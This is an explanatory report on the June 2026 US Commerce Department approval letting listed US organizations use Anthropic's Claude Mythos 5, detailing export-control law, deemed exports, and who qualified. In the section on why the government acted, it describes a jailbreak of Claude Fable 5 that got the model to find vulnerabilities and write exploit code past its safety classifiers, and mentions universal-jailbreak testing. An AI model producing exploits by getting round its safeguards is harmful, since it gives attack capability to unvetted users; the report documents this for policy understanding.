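# The June 2026 US approval for "trusted partners" to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5: who qualified and on what terms

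## How Mythos 5 came to need government approval

On June 26, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, to give a list of organizations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lutnick wrote to the company that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions.

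The June 26 approval partly reversed an order from two weeks earlier. On June 12, Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a government license to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all users worldwide. Fable 5 stayed off after the approval. Most of what is publicly known about the wording of either letter comes from journalists who saw copies.

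### The models and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, it said it had no plans to release the model generally. The model was very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let attackers break in, and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

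Because attackers could exploit such flaws before defenders repaired them, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview by invitation only, through a program called Project Glasswing, to organizations that would use it for defense. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic therefore already kept its own list of approved users, some of them foreign, before the Commerce Department stepped in.

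On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, an upgrade to Mythos Preview, to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for potentially harmful requests. When a classifier detects a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

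Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could expose the abilities of Mythos 5. A broad enough jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, would give any Fable 5 customer the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Before the launch, Anthropic offered outside hackers rewards for finding flaws. They spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial, and Anthropic conceded at launch that it probably could not rule such jailbreaks out. US officials had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company told Reuters, in a story Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign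 military intelligence* (2026).

### Export licenses and deemed exports

The legal tool Lutnick used three days later comes from export law. An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles these licenses for civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement the act.

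In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company directly that it needs a license for a stated kind of export, whereas ordinarily a company can look up its product in a published control list. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

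Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for ECRA, "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as shipping something across a border. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups such as refugees. The term also includes foreign governments and any company or other body not organized under US law.

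Export lawyers call a release of this kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's own country. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* illustrates the rule with infrared cameras. If an engineer at a US laboratory passes controlled infrared camera technology to a Chinese colleague, the government may regulate the exchange as if it had happened in China, even though nothing left the building. The rule would not apply if the colleague were a permanent resident of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. News reports on the Anthropic case, and Anthropic itself, mostly use the term "foreign nationals", which is broader than the legal term "foreign person" because it includes foreign citizens with US permanent residence.

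### The letter of June 12

Anthropic received Lutnick's first letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The letter, addressed to chief executive Dario Amodei, required a license for any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement also covered deemed exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. It applied to Glasswing partners abroad, the foreign staff of American customers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

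Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic could apply for licenses through the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. An application seemed unlikely to succeed because Lutnick had relied in part on section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

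Anthropic suspended both models for everyone that same evening, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained. It left its other models running. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Some later accounts get the date of the shutdown wrong. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts it a day after the directive, but a Fortune (2026) story time-stamped 12:25 am on June 13 placed it late on Friday.

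### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion, meaning that a controlled item reaches a user or a use that the controls exist to prevent. The two sides later argued in public about a different reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters story in Dawn. This follows the wording of section 744.22, which lets BIS require a license where it sees an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to bodies such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Lutnick also cited an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether either provision applies to a model that customers use over the internet.

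Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the same letter, wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two readings are compatible, because Lutnick named the risk that the regulation covers but, as far as the published accounts show, did not give the facts behind his belief in it. Anthropic likewise complained that it had received no specific details of the concern. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 what facts and technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had taken part in the evaluations. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

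The public argument was about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

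David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account in a post on X on June 13. He said officials warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

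In a June 12 statement, Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws it turned up minor. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said the government had so far offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought the matter was a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

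The public evidence tends to support Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved prompts meant to support defensive work and no mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, also support its view. The public case for a grave flaw rests mainly on Sacks's description. Still, the code at issue was a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. Defenders write these every day to understand what they need to fix, but an attacker would begin with one too, so output that an engineer considers routine could alarm an official.

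It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to act. Its June 12 statement and longer June 30 account don't mention any request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the letter arrived, so in them the company neither confirms nor denies the central charge. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company on Friday, June 12. If that was the first contact, any refusal came within hours of the warning, rather than after days of ignoring officials. The four House members asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concern and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

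The two sides were already in conflict. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein writes that, from Anthropic's perspective, the June order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a campaign to punish the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

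### From the talks to the return of both models

Negotiations began almost immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined their meeting at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, a source told Reuters. In an open letter on June 14, over 80 security executives and other specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, called on the administration to end the restrictions, Dawn reported.

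Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, played a prominent part in the company's talks with the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, cited unnamed sources who said that Brown had met Lutnick and other senior officials, and that Amodei's hands-off role had helped reduce friction. Lutnick addressed his second letter to Brown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*; the first had gone to Amodei. This suggests that Brown led the talks for Anthropic, though Bloomberg's sources said only that he was involved.

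The second letter is the June 26 approval. It came two weeks after the first, not one week as Mayer Brown reports. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipients were the organizations on his list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. He made no change for Fable 5.

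Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had already made commitments on security risks and on reporting malicious activity, according to DW, which cites a Reuters account of that day's letter. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On June 30, Anthropic said it had restored the model for the US organizations approved on June 26 and was still working with the government to expand access to the other US and foreign Glasswing partners. On July 1, it announced in a one-line update that access to both models had been restored, but did not specify which Mythos 5 users it meant.

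## What the June 26 letter permits

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick removed a license requirement for one model, Claude Mythos 5, and only for a closed list of recipients. The rest of the June 12 order stayed in force, and he kept the power to change the list.

### The published wording

Neither the Commerce Department, Anthropic, nor any news outlet appears to have published the June 26 letter. The government does not make is-informed letters public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg did publish the June 12 letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

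The letter's wording therefore comes from journalists at four outlets. Semafor broke the story at 6:30 pm Eastern time on June 26, and Axios, Bloomberg and the Washington Examiner followed with their own quotations. Semafor and Axios printed the central sentence in identical words, so its text is fairly reliable. Other passages come from a single outlet. Of the four, only Axios quoted the phrases "diversion risks" and "at any time", and only the Washington Examiner quoted the words that keep the remaining requirements in force. An unquoted passage could change how the letter applies in some cases, as could a definition in Annex A, the attachment that names the approved organizations.

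### The finding on safeguards

Lutnick gave his reasons in general terms. Wingrove and Metz reported for Bloomberg that he credited Anthropic with working "to address risks associated with the Covered Models", meaning Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He wrote that these efforts had "yielded significant progress" and cited a commitment by Anthropic to cooperate on protocols, standards and releases, without giving details.

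The Commerce Department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks," according to Axios, and Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. On June 12 he had relied on a regulation about diversion to foreign military intelligence, and two weeks later he accepted that risk for certain recipients. The quoted passages do not describe the evaluation or identify the safeguards, and Axios and Bloomberg both wrote that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

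Lutnick probably meant "safeguards" more broadly than Anthropic, which generally uses the word for protections such as safety classifiers. Mythos 5 has fewer of those protections than Fable 5 but came back first, which makes more sense if he was relying on who would receive the model and what Anthropic had promised. Wingrove and Metz similarly concluded from the continued block on Fable 5 that the government was still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's added limits.

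### The exemption

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would no longer need a license to export or reexport Mythos 5, or to transfer it within a foreign country. Mythos 5 is the only model the exemption covers. He also exempted deemed exports and their equivalent abroad, deemed reexports. He had listed the same five kinds of transaction on June 12, as quoted by News Times, so for the recipients he named, the exemption covers every kind of transaction in the original requirement.

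Those recipients are the "entities identified in Annex A", their "foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own foreign national employees.

The exemption removed the license requirement for the listed recipients, whereas a license would have authorized particular exports and left the requirement in place. Anthropic therefore did not have to apply for a license or overcome the presumption of denial that BIS applies to such requests. Press accounts of the two weeks describe daily talks but do not mention an application.

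As far as the quoted passages show, the exemption also left Anthropic free to turn away a listed organization or hold it to Project Glasswing's security requirements.

Lutnick found safeguards sufficient for "certain trusted partners", which is a judgment about particular users and does not certify Mythos 5 as safe. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, made a more technical judgment, but it concerned Fable 5, the model that Lutnick had kept under control on June 26. Anthropic reported on June 30 that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

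In the June 26 letter, Lutnick revised the June 12 controls but did not repeal them. He wrote that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", the Washington Examiner reported. On June 30 he lifted the controls altogether. The exemption had a legal effect for only four days, because after that there was no license requirement to be exempt from.

Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Lutnick dealt explicitly with deemed exports. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argued that the letter did little to settle whether export controls suit AI models. An exemption makes sense only if a requirement exists, so by granting one, Lutnick held to his position that giving someone access to a model on Anthropic's servers can be an export. Many export lawyers dispute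 that position.

### The powers Lutnick kept

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios. If circumstances changed, he could also "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements".

Axios reported no condition on Lutnick's power to change the list in Annex A. If he had removed a bank, Anthropic would again have needed a license to give the bank's foreign staff access. He could change the license requirements only if circumstances changed, but he would judge whether they had. That power covers both models, and he could use it to tighten the controls on Mythos 5 or loosen those on Fable 5.

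None of the quoted passages set a notice period, require reasons or offer an appeal. Since an is-informed letter takes effect immediately, a partner could have lost access as suddenly as every user did on June 12. Lutnick also addressed the letter only to Anthropic, so the listed organizations had no direct promise from the government that their access would last.

He may not have needed to reserve either power. The June 12 letter already allowed for later revisions, and BIS could presumably have sent another is-informed letter if it saw a new risk of diversion. The two sentences may have served mainly to warn that the arrangement was provisional.

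They also changed who controlled the list. Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners itself, but during the four days of the exemption, it could extend the exemption to another organization only if Lutnick added the name, however well Anthropic had vetted the organization.

### How the exemption applies to particular users

Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic needed a license if a user was outside the United States or was a foreign person anywhere. The table applies both letters to eight cases for June 26 to June 30. It assumes, as Lutnick did, that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. All cases concern Mythos 5 unless the table names Fable 5.

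| User | License needed under the June 12 letter? | License needed after June 26? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on an H-1B visa at a listed bank | Yes | No | Quoted text |
| Green-card holder working in the United States | No | No | Legal definition of "foreign person" |
| US citizen working in the United States for an unlisted US company | No | No | Inference from the June 12 text; some press reports suggest otherwise |
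| Foreign subsidiary of a listed company | Yes | Yes, unless Annex A covers it | Inference |
| Foreign contractor at a listed company | Yes | Probably | Inference |
| Foreign customer of a listed cloud provider | Yes | Probably, unless also listed | Inference |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Yes | No for Mythos 5, yes for Fable 5 | Quoted text |
| Foreign user of Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Quoted text and press accounts |

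An engineer on an H-1B visa is a foreign person because the visa allows only a temporary stay in the United States. If the engineer is Indian, a release in New York counts as an export to India under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule. The exemption covers this case because the engineer is a foreign national employee of a listed organization.

The passages that reporters have quoted from the letter don't exclude any nationality. On its face, the exemption covers a Chinese or Russian citizen employed by a listed bank just as it covers a Canadian. Yet Lutnick had justified the June 12 order by citing the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. He may have trusted the listed employers to vet their staff, or an unquoted part of the letter may contain exclusions.

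A green-card holder working in the United States never needed the exemption, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not apply the deemed-export rules to permanent residents. But if a green-card holder or a US citizen logged in from Toronto, Anthropic would be sending the model abroad, and the June 12 wording would seem to require a license regardless of the user's nationality. If the user works for a listed organization, the exemption presumably covers this access too. Lutnick mentioned only the organization's foreign employees separately, but access by an American employee on a business trip is most naturally read as access by the organization itself.

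#### US citizens at unlisted companies

News reports differ most from the text of the June 12 letter about US citizens working in the United States for companies that were not on the list. Axios reported on June 26 that export controls still applied to all organizations the administration had not explicitly approved. This could suggest that an American company needed Lutnick's permission even if all its staff were American. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026) supports the same reading, since it described the June 12 requirement as covering the "domestic transfer" of the models.

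The letter itself was narrower. Lutnick used the term "transfer (in-country)", which in the export regulations means a transfer within a foreign country. US citizens and companies organized under US law are not foreign persons, so giving them access in the United States is neither an export nor a deemed export.

Other readings of the June 12 letter support this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order targeted access by foreign nationals and that US personnel "would not independently present the same access issue". Chris McGuire told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the controls covered access from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Axios' statement that controls remained is still correct in one sense, because Anthropic would have needed a license to serve the foreign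 staff or overseas offices of any unlisted organization.

Listing an American company therefore mattered mainly for its foreign employees and its operations abroad. The June 12 order had never required a license for its American staff working in the United States, so the letter did not need to authorize their access.

In practice, unlisted companies gained no access, because Anthropic had cut off Americans along with everyone else. An unlisted company might have promised to limit use to Americans and permanent residents working inside the United States, but there is no public sign that Anthropic offered such an arrangement. Anthropic described the June 26 letter as notice that it could redeploy the model to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", and it treated the list as the limit on who could receive the model.

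Officials may have wanted to shut out Americans too from the start. One told Axios in June that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which implies a broader shutdown than a ban on foreign users. But an official's stated aim does not widen the license requirement. The evidence fits an order that formally restricted only foreign access but also shut out Americans, because Anthropic could not separate the two groups.

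#### Subsidiaries, contractors and cloud customers

A subsidiary incorporated in Germany is a foreign person even if an American company owns all of it. Lutnick exempted the "entities identified in Annex A" and their employees. If Annex A names only the American parent, the exemption, read literally, does not cover the German subsidiary or its staff, because the subsidiary is a separate entity. The exemption does cover them if Annex A names the subsidiary or defines each entry to include subsidiaries.

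An overseas branch is different because it belongs to the same legal entity as the head office. Suppose a listed American bank employs an Indian engineer at its London branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reexport rule treats a release in London to a citizen of a third country as a deemed reexport to that country, here India. The exemption includes deemed reexports, so the engineer could use Mythos 5.

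The word "employees" causes a similar problem for contractors. Companies often hire outside specialists for security work, and a foreign specialist on another firm's payroll is not ordinarily an employee of the listed company. Anthropic would probably have needed a license for that person unless the specialist's own firm was also on the list. It would not have needed one for an American contractor working in the United States.

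Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Listing a provider exempts the provider and its employees, but not its customers. A listed provider could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems, and its customers would benefit from the repairs without using the model themselves. An unlisted foreign company that bought access to Mythos 5 from the provider would not be exempt.

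Products that use the model in the background are harder to classify. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows might call Anthropic's models through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Suppose a listed security firm ran Mythos 5 inside its scanning service and sent the results to a foreign client. The client would receive the model's answers but never operate the model. Whether this counts as an export of Mythos 5 depends on whether export law covers remote access and model outputs, and none of the quoted passages in the June 26 letter address that question.

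#### Anthropic's staff and Fable 5 users

Rozenshtein had warned that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The June 26 exemption removed that obstacle for Mythos 5.

On a literal reading, the letter left Anthropic's foreign researchers still needing a license to work with Fable 5. Over those two weeks, Anthropic was training a new classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon had reported in that model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a researcher cleared for Mythos 5 already had access to its full cybersecurity abilities. Barring that researcher from Fable 5, the more restricted version, would have protected very little. Lutnick may not have considered the case, or he may have addressed it elsewhere in the letter.

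The letter changed nothing for Fable 5's customers. The Washington Examiner and Semafor both reported that it did not mention Fable. But Lutnick's term "Covered Models" includes Fable 5, so it is safer to say, as Bloomberg did, that he mentioned no change to the restrictions on it. Foreign users still needed a license. Americans in the US did not, for the same reason as the employees of unlisted companies, but they had no access either until Anthropic restored Fable 5 for everyone on July 1.

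### Why Mythos Preview stayed available

Some Glasswing partners could use a Mythos model throughout the dispute, because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered since April, stayed online while Mythos 5 was off. About 200 organizations belonged to Glasswing at the time. Techzine, a technology news site, cited Bloomberg in reporting that at least some of them had kept their access. It also reported that Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, had confirmed it still had the model.

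An is-informed letter creates a license requirement only for the items it covers, and Lutnick's June 12 letter covered "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as the Harvard Law Review quotes it. Anthropic also read the order as limited to those two models and kept its others available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The partners who kept Mythos Preview therefore did not need the June 26 exemption to continue using it, even if they were foreign.

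Techzine described initial confusion among Glasswing members about which models the order covered. Lutnick's wording may have contributed, because elsewhere in the letter he referred more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include Mythos Preview if read alone.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing but then learned that access was no longer possible. Techzine inferred from this that Anthropic was assessing organizations one by one in light of the export restrictions. The June 12 letter did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from ENISA, so either the invitation was for Mythos 5 or Anthropic was being more cautious than the letter required.

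It is not obvious why Lutnick did not restrict Mythos Preview. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. If that was a main reason for the controls, it would seem to apply to Mythos Preview too, since Anthropic had also given that model to foreign organizations. The omission fits better with an order written in response to the jailbreak, which involved Fable 5 and therefore the model it shares with Mythos 5.

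## Who counts as a trusted partner

The June 26 letter, including Annex A, remains unpublished, and no journalist seems to have obtained a name from the annex. Press reports and Anthropic's statements give only the annex's approximate size, a general description of its members and the fact that they are American.

### The organizations in Annex A

An unnamed source told Reuters that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 companies, in a story carried by GDN Online. The source said many of the approved companies already belonged to Project Glasswing. Semafor and the Washington Examiner also reported more than 100 US institutions and said they included government agencies. The details about the Fortune 500 and Glasswing come only from the Reuters source. None of the three outlets wrote that its reporters had seen the annex.

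In its public statement, Anthropic called the members US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", meaning systems such as power, water and banking. It told reporters they were "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fatimah called them cybersecurity firms, which is narrower than either description. The group was small compared with the need Anthropic had described on June 2, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools.

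The Epoch Times, which also obtained the letter, reported that the Commerce Department had not explained how it picked the partners, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company had just limited a release at the government's request, wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

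No public source confirms that Lutnick chose the Glasswing members whose names are public. Wingrove and Metz listed Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft among the firms that had Mythos through the program in June. Several of them may well be in Annex A, since they are large American companies that Anthropic had already vetted, but their membership shows only that Anthropic chose them. Cisco, like Dragos, told Bloomberg during the shutdown that it still had Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco's continued access isn't evidence that it is in Annex A, because the June 12 order did not cover Mythos Preview.

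### Four meanings of "trusted partner"

Officials, companies and commentators used "trusted partner" in at least four senses in June 2026. An organization could be a trusted partner in one sense but not another.

| Meaning | Who chooses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Meets Anthropic's security requirements; an attack on its code could be catastrophic |
| Organization in Annex A | Lutnick | Unpublished |
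| Early recipient of a model under the June 2 executive order | Apparently the AI developer | None in Reuters' summary of the order |
| Country in the scheme discussed at the G7 | Governments | None made public |

Anthropic has published the most about its criteria for choosing partners. It wrote on June 2 that a successful attack on any partner's codebase could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The government already had some influence on membership, because Anthropic expanded the program after several weeks of work with US officials, security companies and open-source maintainers. But Anthropic chose the partners, and on June 30 it was still calling them "trusted Project Glasswing partners."

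In the June 2 executive order, trusted partners are a developer's early customers. Reuters described a voluntary framework in which developers offer a powerful model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to these partners. OpenAI used the phrase in much the same way on June 26 for the first users of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown reported that OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government.

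Chatham House described attempts at the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable AI that would include only certain countries. Under such a scheme, a Canadian power company might qualify because Canada did. On June 26, however, the same company could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still not been a trusted partner in Lutnick's sense, even though Canada is a close US ally.

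### Glasswing partners left off the list

Glasswing had about 200 members when Lutnick issued the approval. Reuters' source put the membership at about 100, which conflicts with Anthropic's and Bloomberg's figures. The source may have counted only American members, but Reuters did not explain the number.

Anthropic declined to name the roughly 150 members it added on June 2, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times listed 14 of their countries: eight in Europe (including France, Germany and Italy), Australia, New Zealand, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list from a TechCrunch story. The Financial Times also named NATO, Samsung, the American login company Okta and ENISA as new partners, but Tech Jacks Solutions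 could trace those names only to the Financial Times.

Anthropic, Semafor and Chatham House all describe the June 26 group as American. If they are right, every foreign member of Glasswing was left out, including those in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States and Britain. Four days before the approval, the alliance warned that frontier AI could sharply change the cyber threat within months, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

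Some American members were also left out, since Anthropic was still talking to officials on June 30 about access for both American and foreign partners. Nobody has publicly explained how the American partners still waiting differed from those that Lutnick approved.

The number of excluded partners is uncertain. If every organization in Annex A belonged to Glasswing, the approval excluded somewhat fewer than 100 of the program's 200 partners. If Lutnick also approved organizations from outside the program, it excluded more. Anthropic said it had released Mythos 5 to only "a small number" of Glasswing partners before the shutdown, so not all of the excluded partners had lost a model they were using. For the others, the controls delayed an upgrade from Mythos Preview.

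#### SK Telecom

One foreign member had lost access before the June 12 order. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Glasswing in the June expansion. Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the Korea Internet & Security Agency also took part, according to *SKT, '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류···'삼전·하이닉스'와 동승* (강, 2026), a story on the Korean news site Newsway.

Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access. Anthropic complied immediately, and officials did not threaten export controls at that point, according to sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. The White House had in effect removed a Glasswing member without a legal order, so it could influence Anthropic's choice of partners well before Lutnick had his own list.

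The officials were concerned about China. Tom's Hardware reports that their concern was really about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, and that SK Telecom itself had only about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024 and seven employees in the country. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* adds that the group's affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy, and that the group held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. SK Telecom denied any connection to China.

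Accounts differ on how much this case contributed to the June 12 order. The Washington Examiner reported that officials imposed the controls over concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. According to 서 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"*, the Washington Post cited two unnamed White House officials in reporting that the administration had been considering export controls for weeks before it acted. The dispute over SK Telecom may have made officials more willing to use export controls, but it does not by itself explain a worldwide ban, because Anthropic had already cut the company off.

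There is no public evidence that anyone in China obtained Mythos through SK Telecom. Published reports describe business ties that worried officials, a much weaker claim than the Examiner's wording suggests.

#### The European Union

The EU lost an offer of access before it could use it. At a May 29 meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic invited the European Commission to arrange access for ENISA. The EU still had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA would have been the first EU agency to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

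Anthropic withdrew the offer less than two weeks later, apparently on June 12, the day of the order. Techzine reported only that ENISA had learned of the decision "last week". Chatham House writes that the EU lost access days after Anthropic offered it. The timing is right, but the wording could suggest that ENISA had been using the model.

The Commission then took the matter to the US government. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) pointed out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. The talks had produced no access by June 26, and Lutnick's list did not give ENISA access either. The agency received Mythos 5 only later, for defensive use.

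### US government agencies

Semafor and the Washington Examiner reported that the approved institutions included government agencies, but neither named one. Anthropic did not mention agencies separately, although its phrase "cyber defenders" could include them. Agencies are a hard case because parts of the government had already taken opposite positions on Anthropic.

In February, the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic and to make its vendors do the same, and in March it declared the company a supply-chain risk. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview in April, two sources told Axios. CAISI was reportedly evaluating the model as well. Axios also reported that month that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access.

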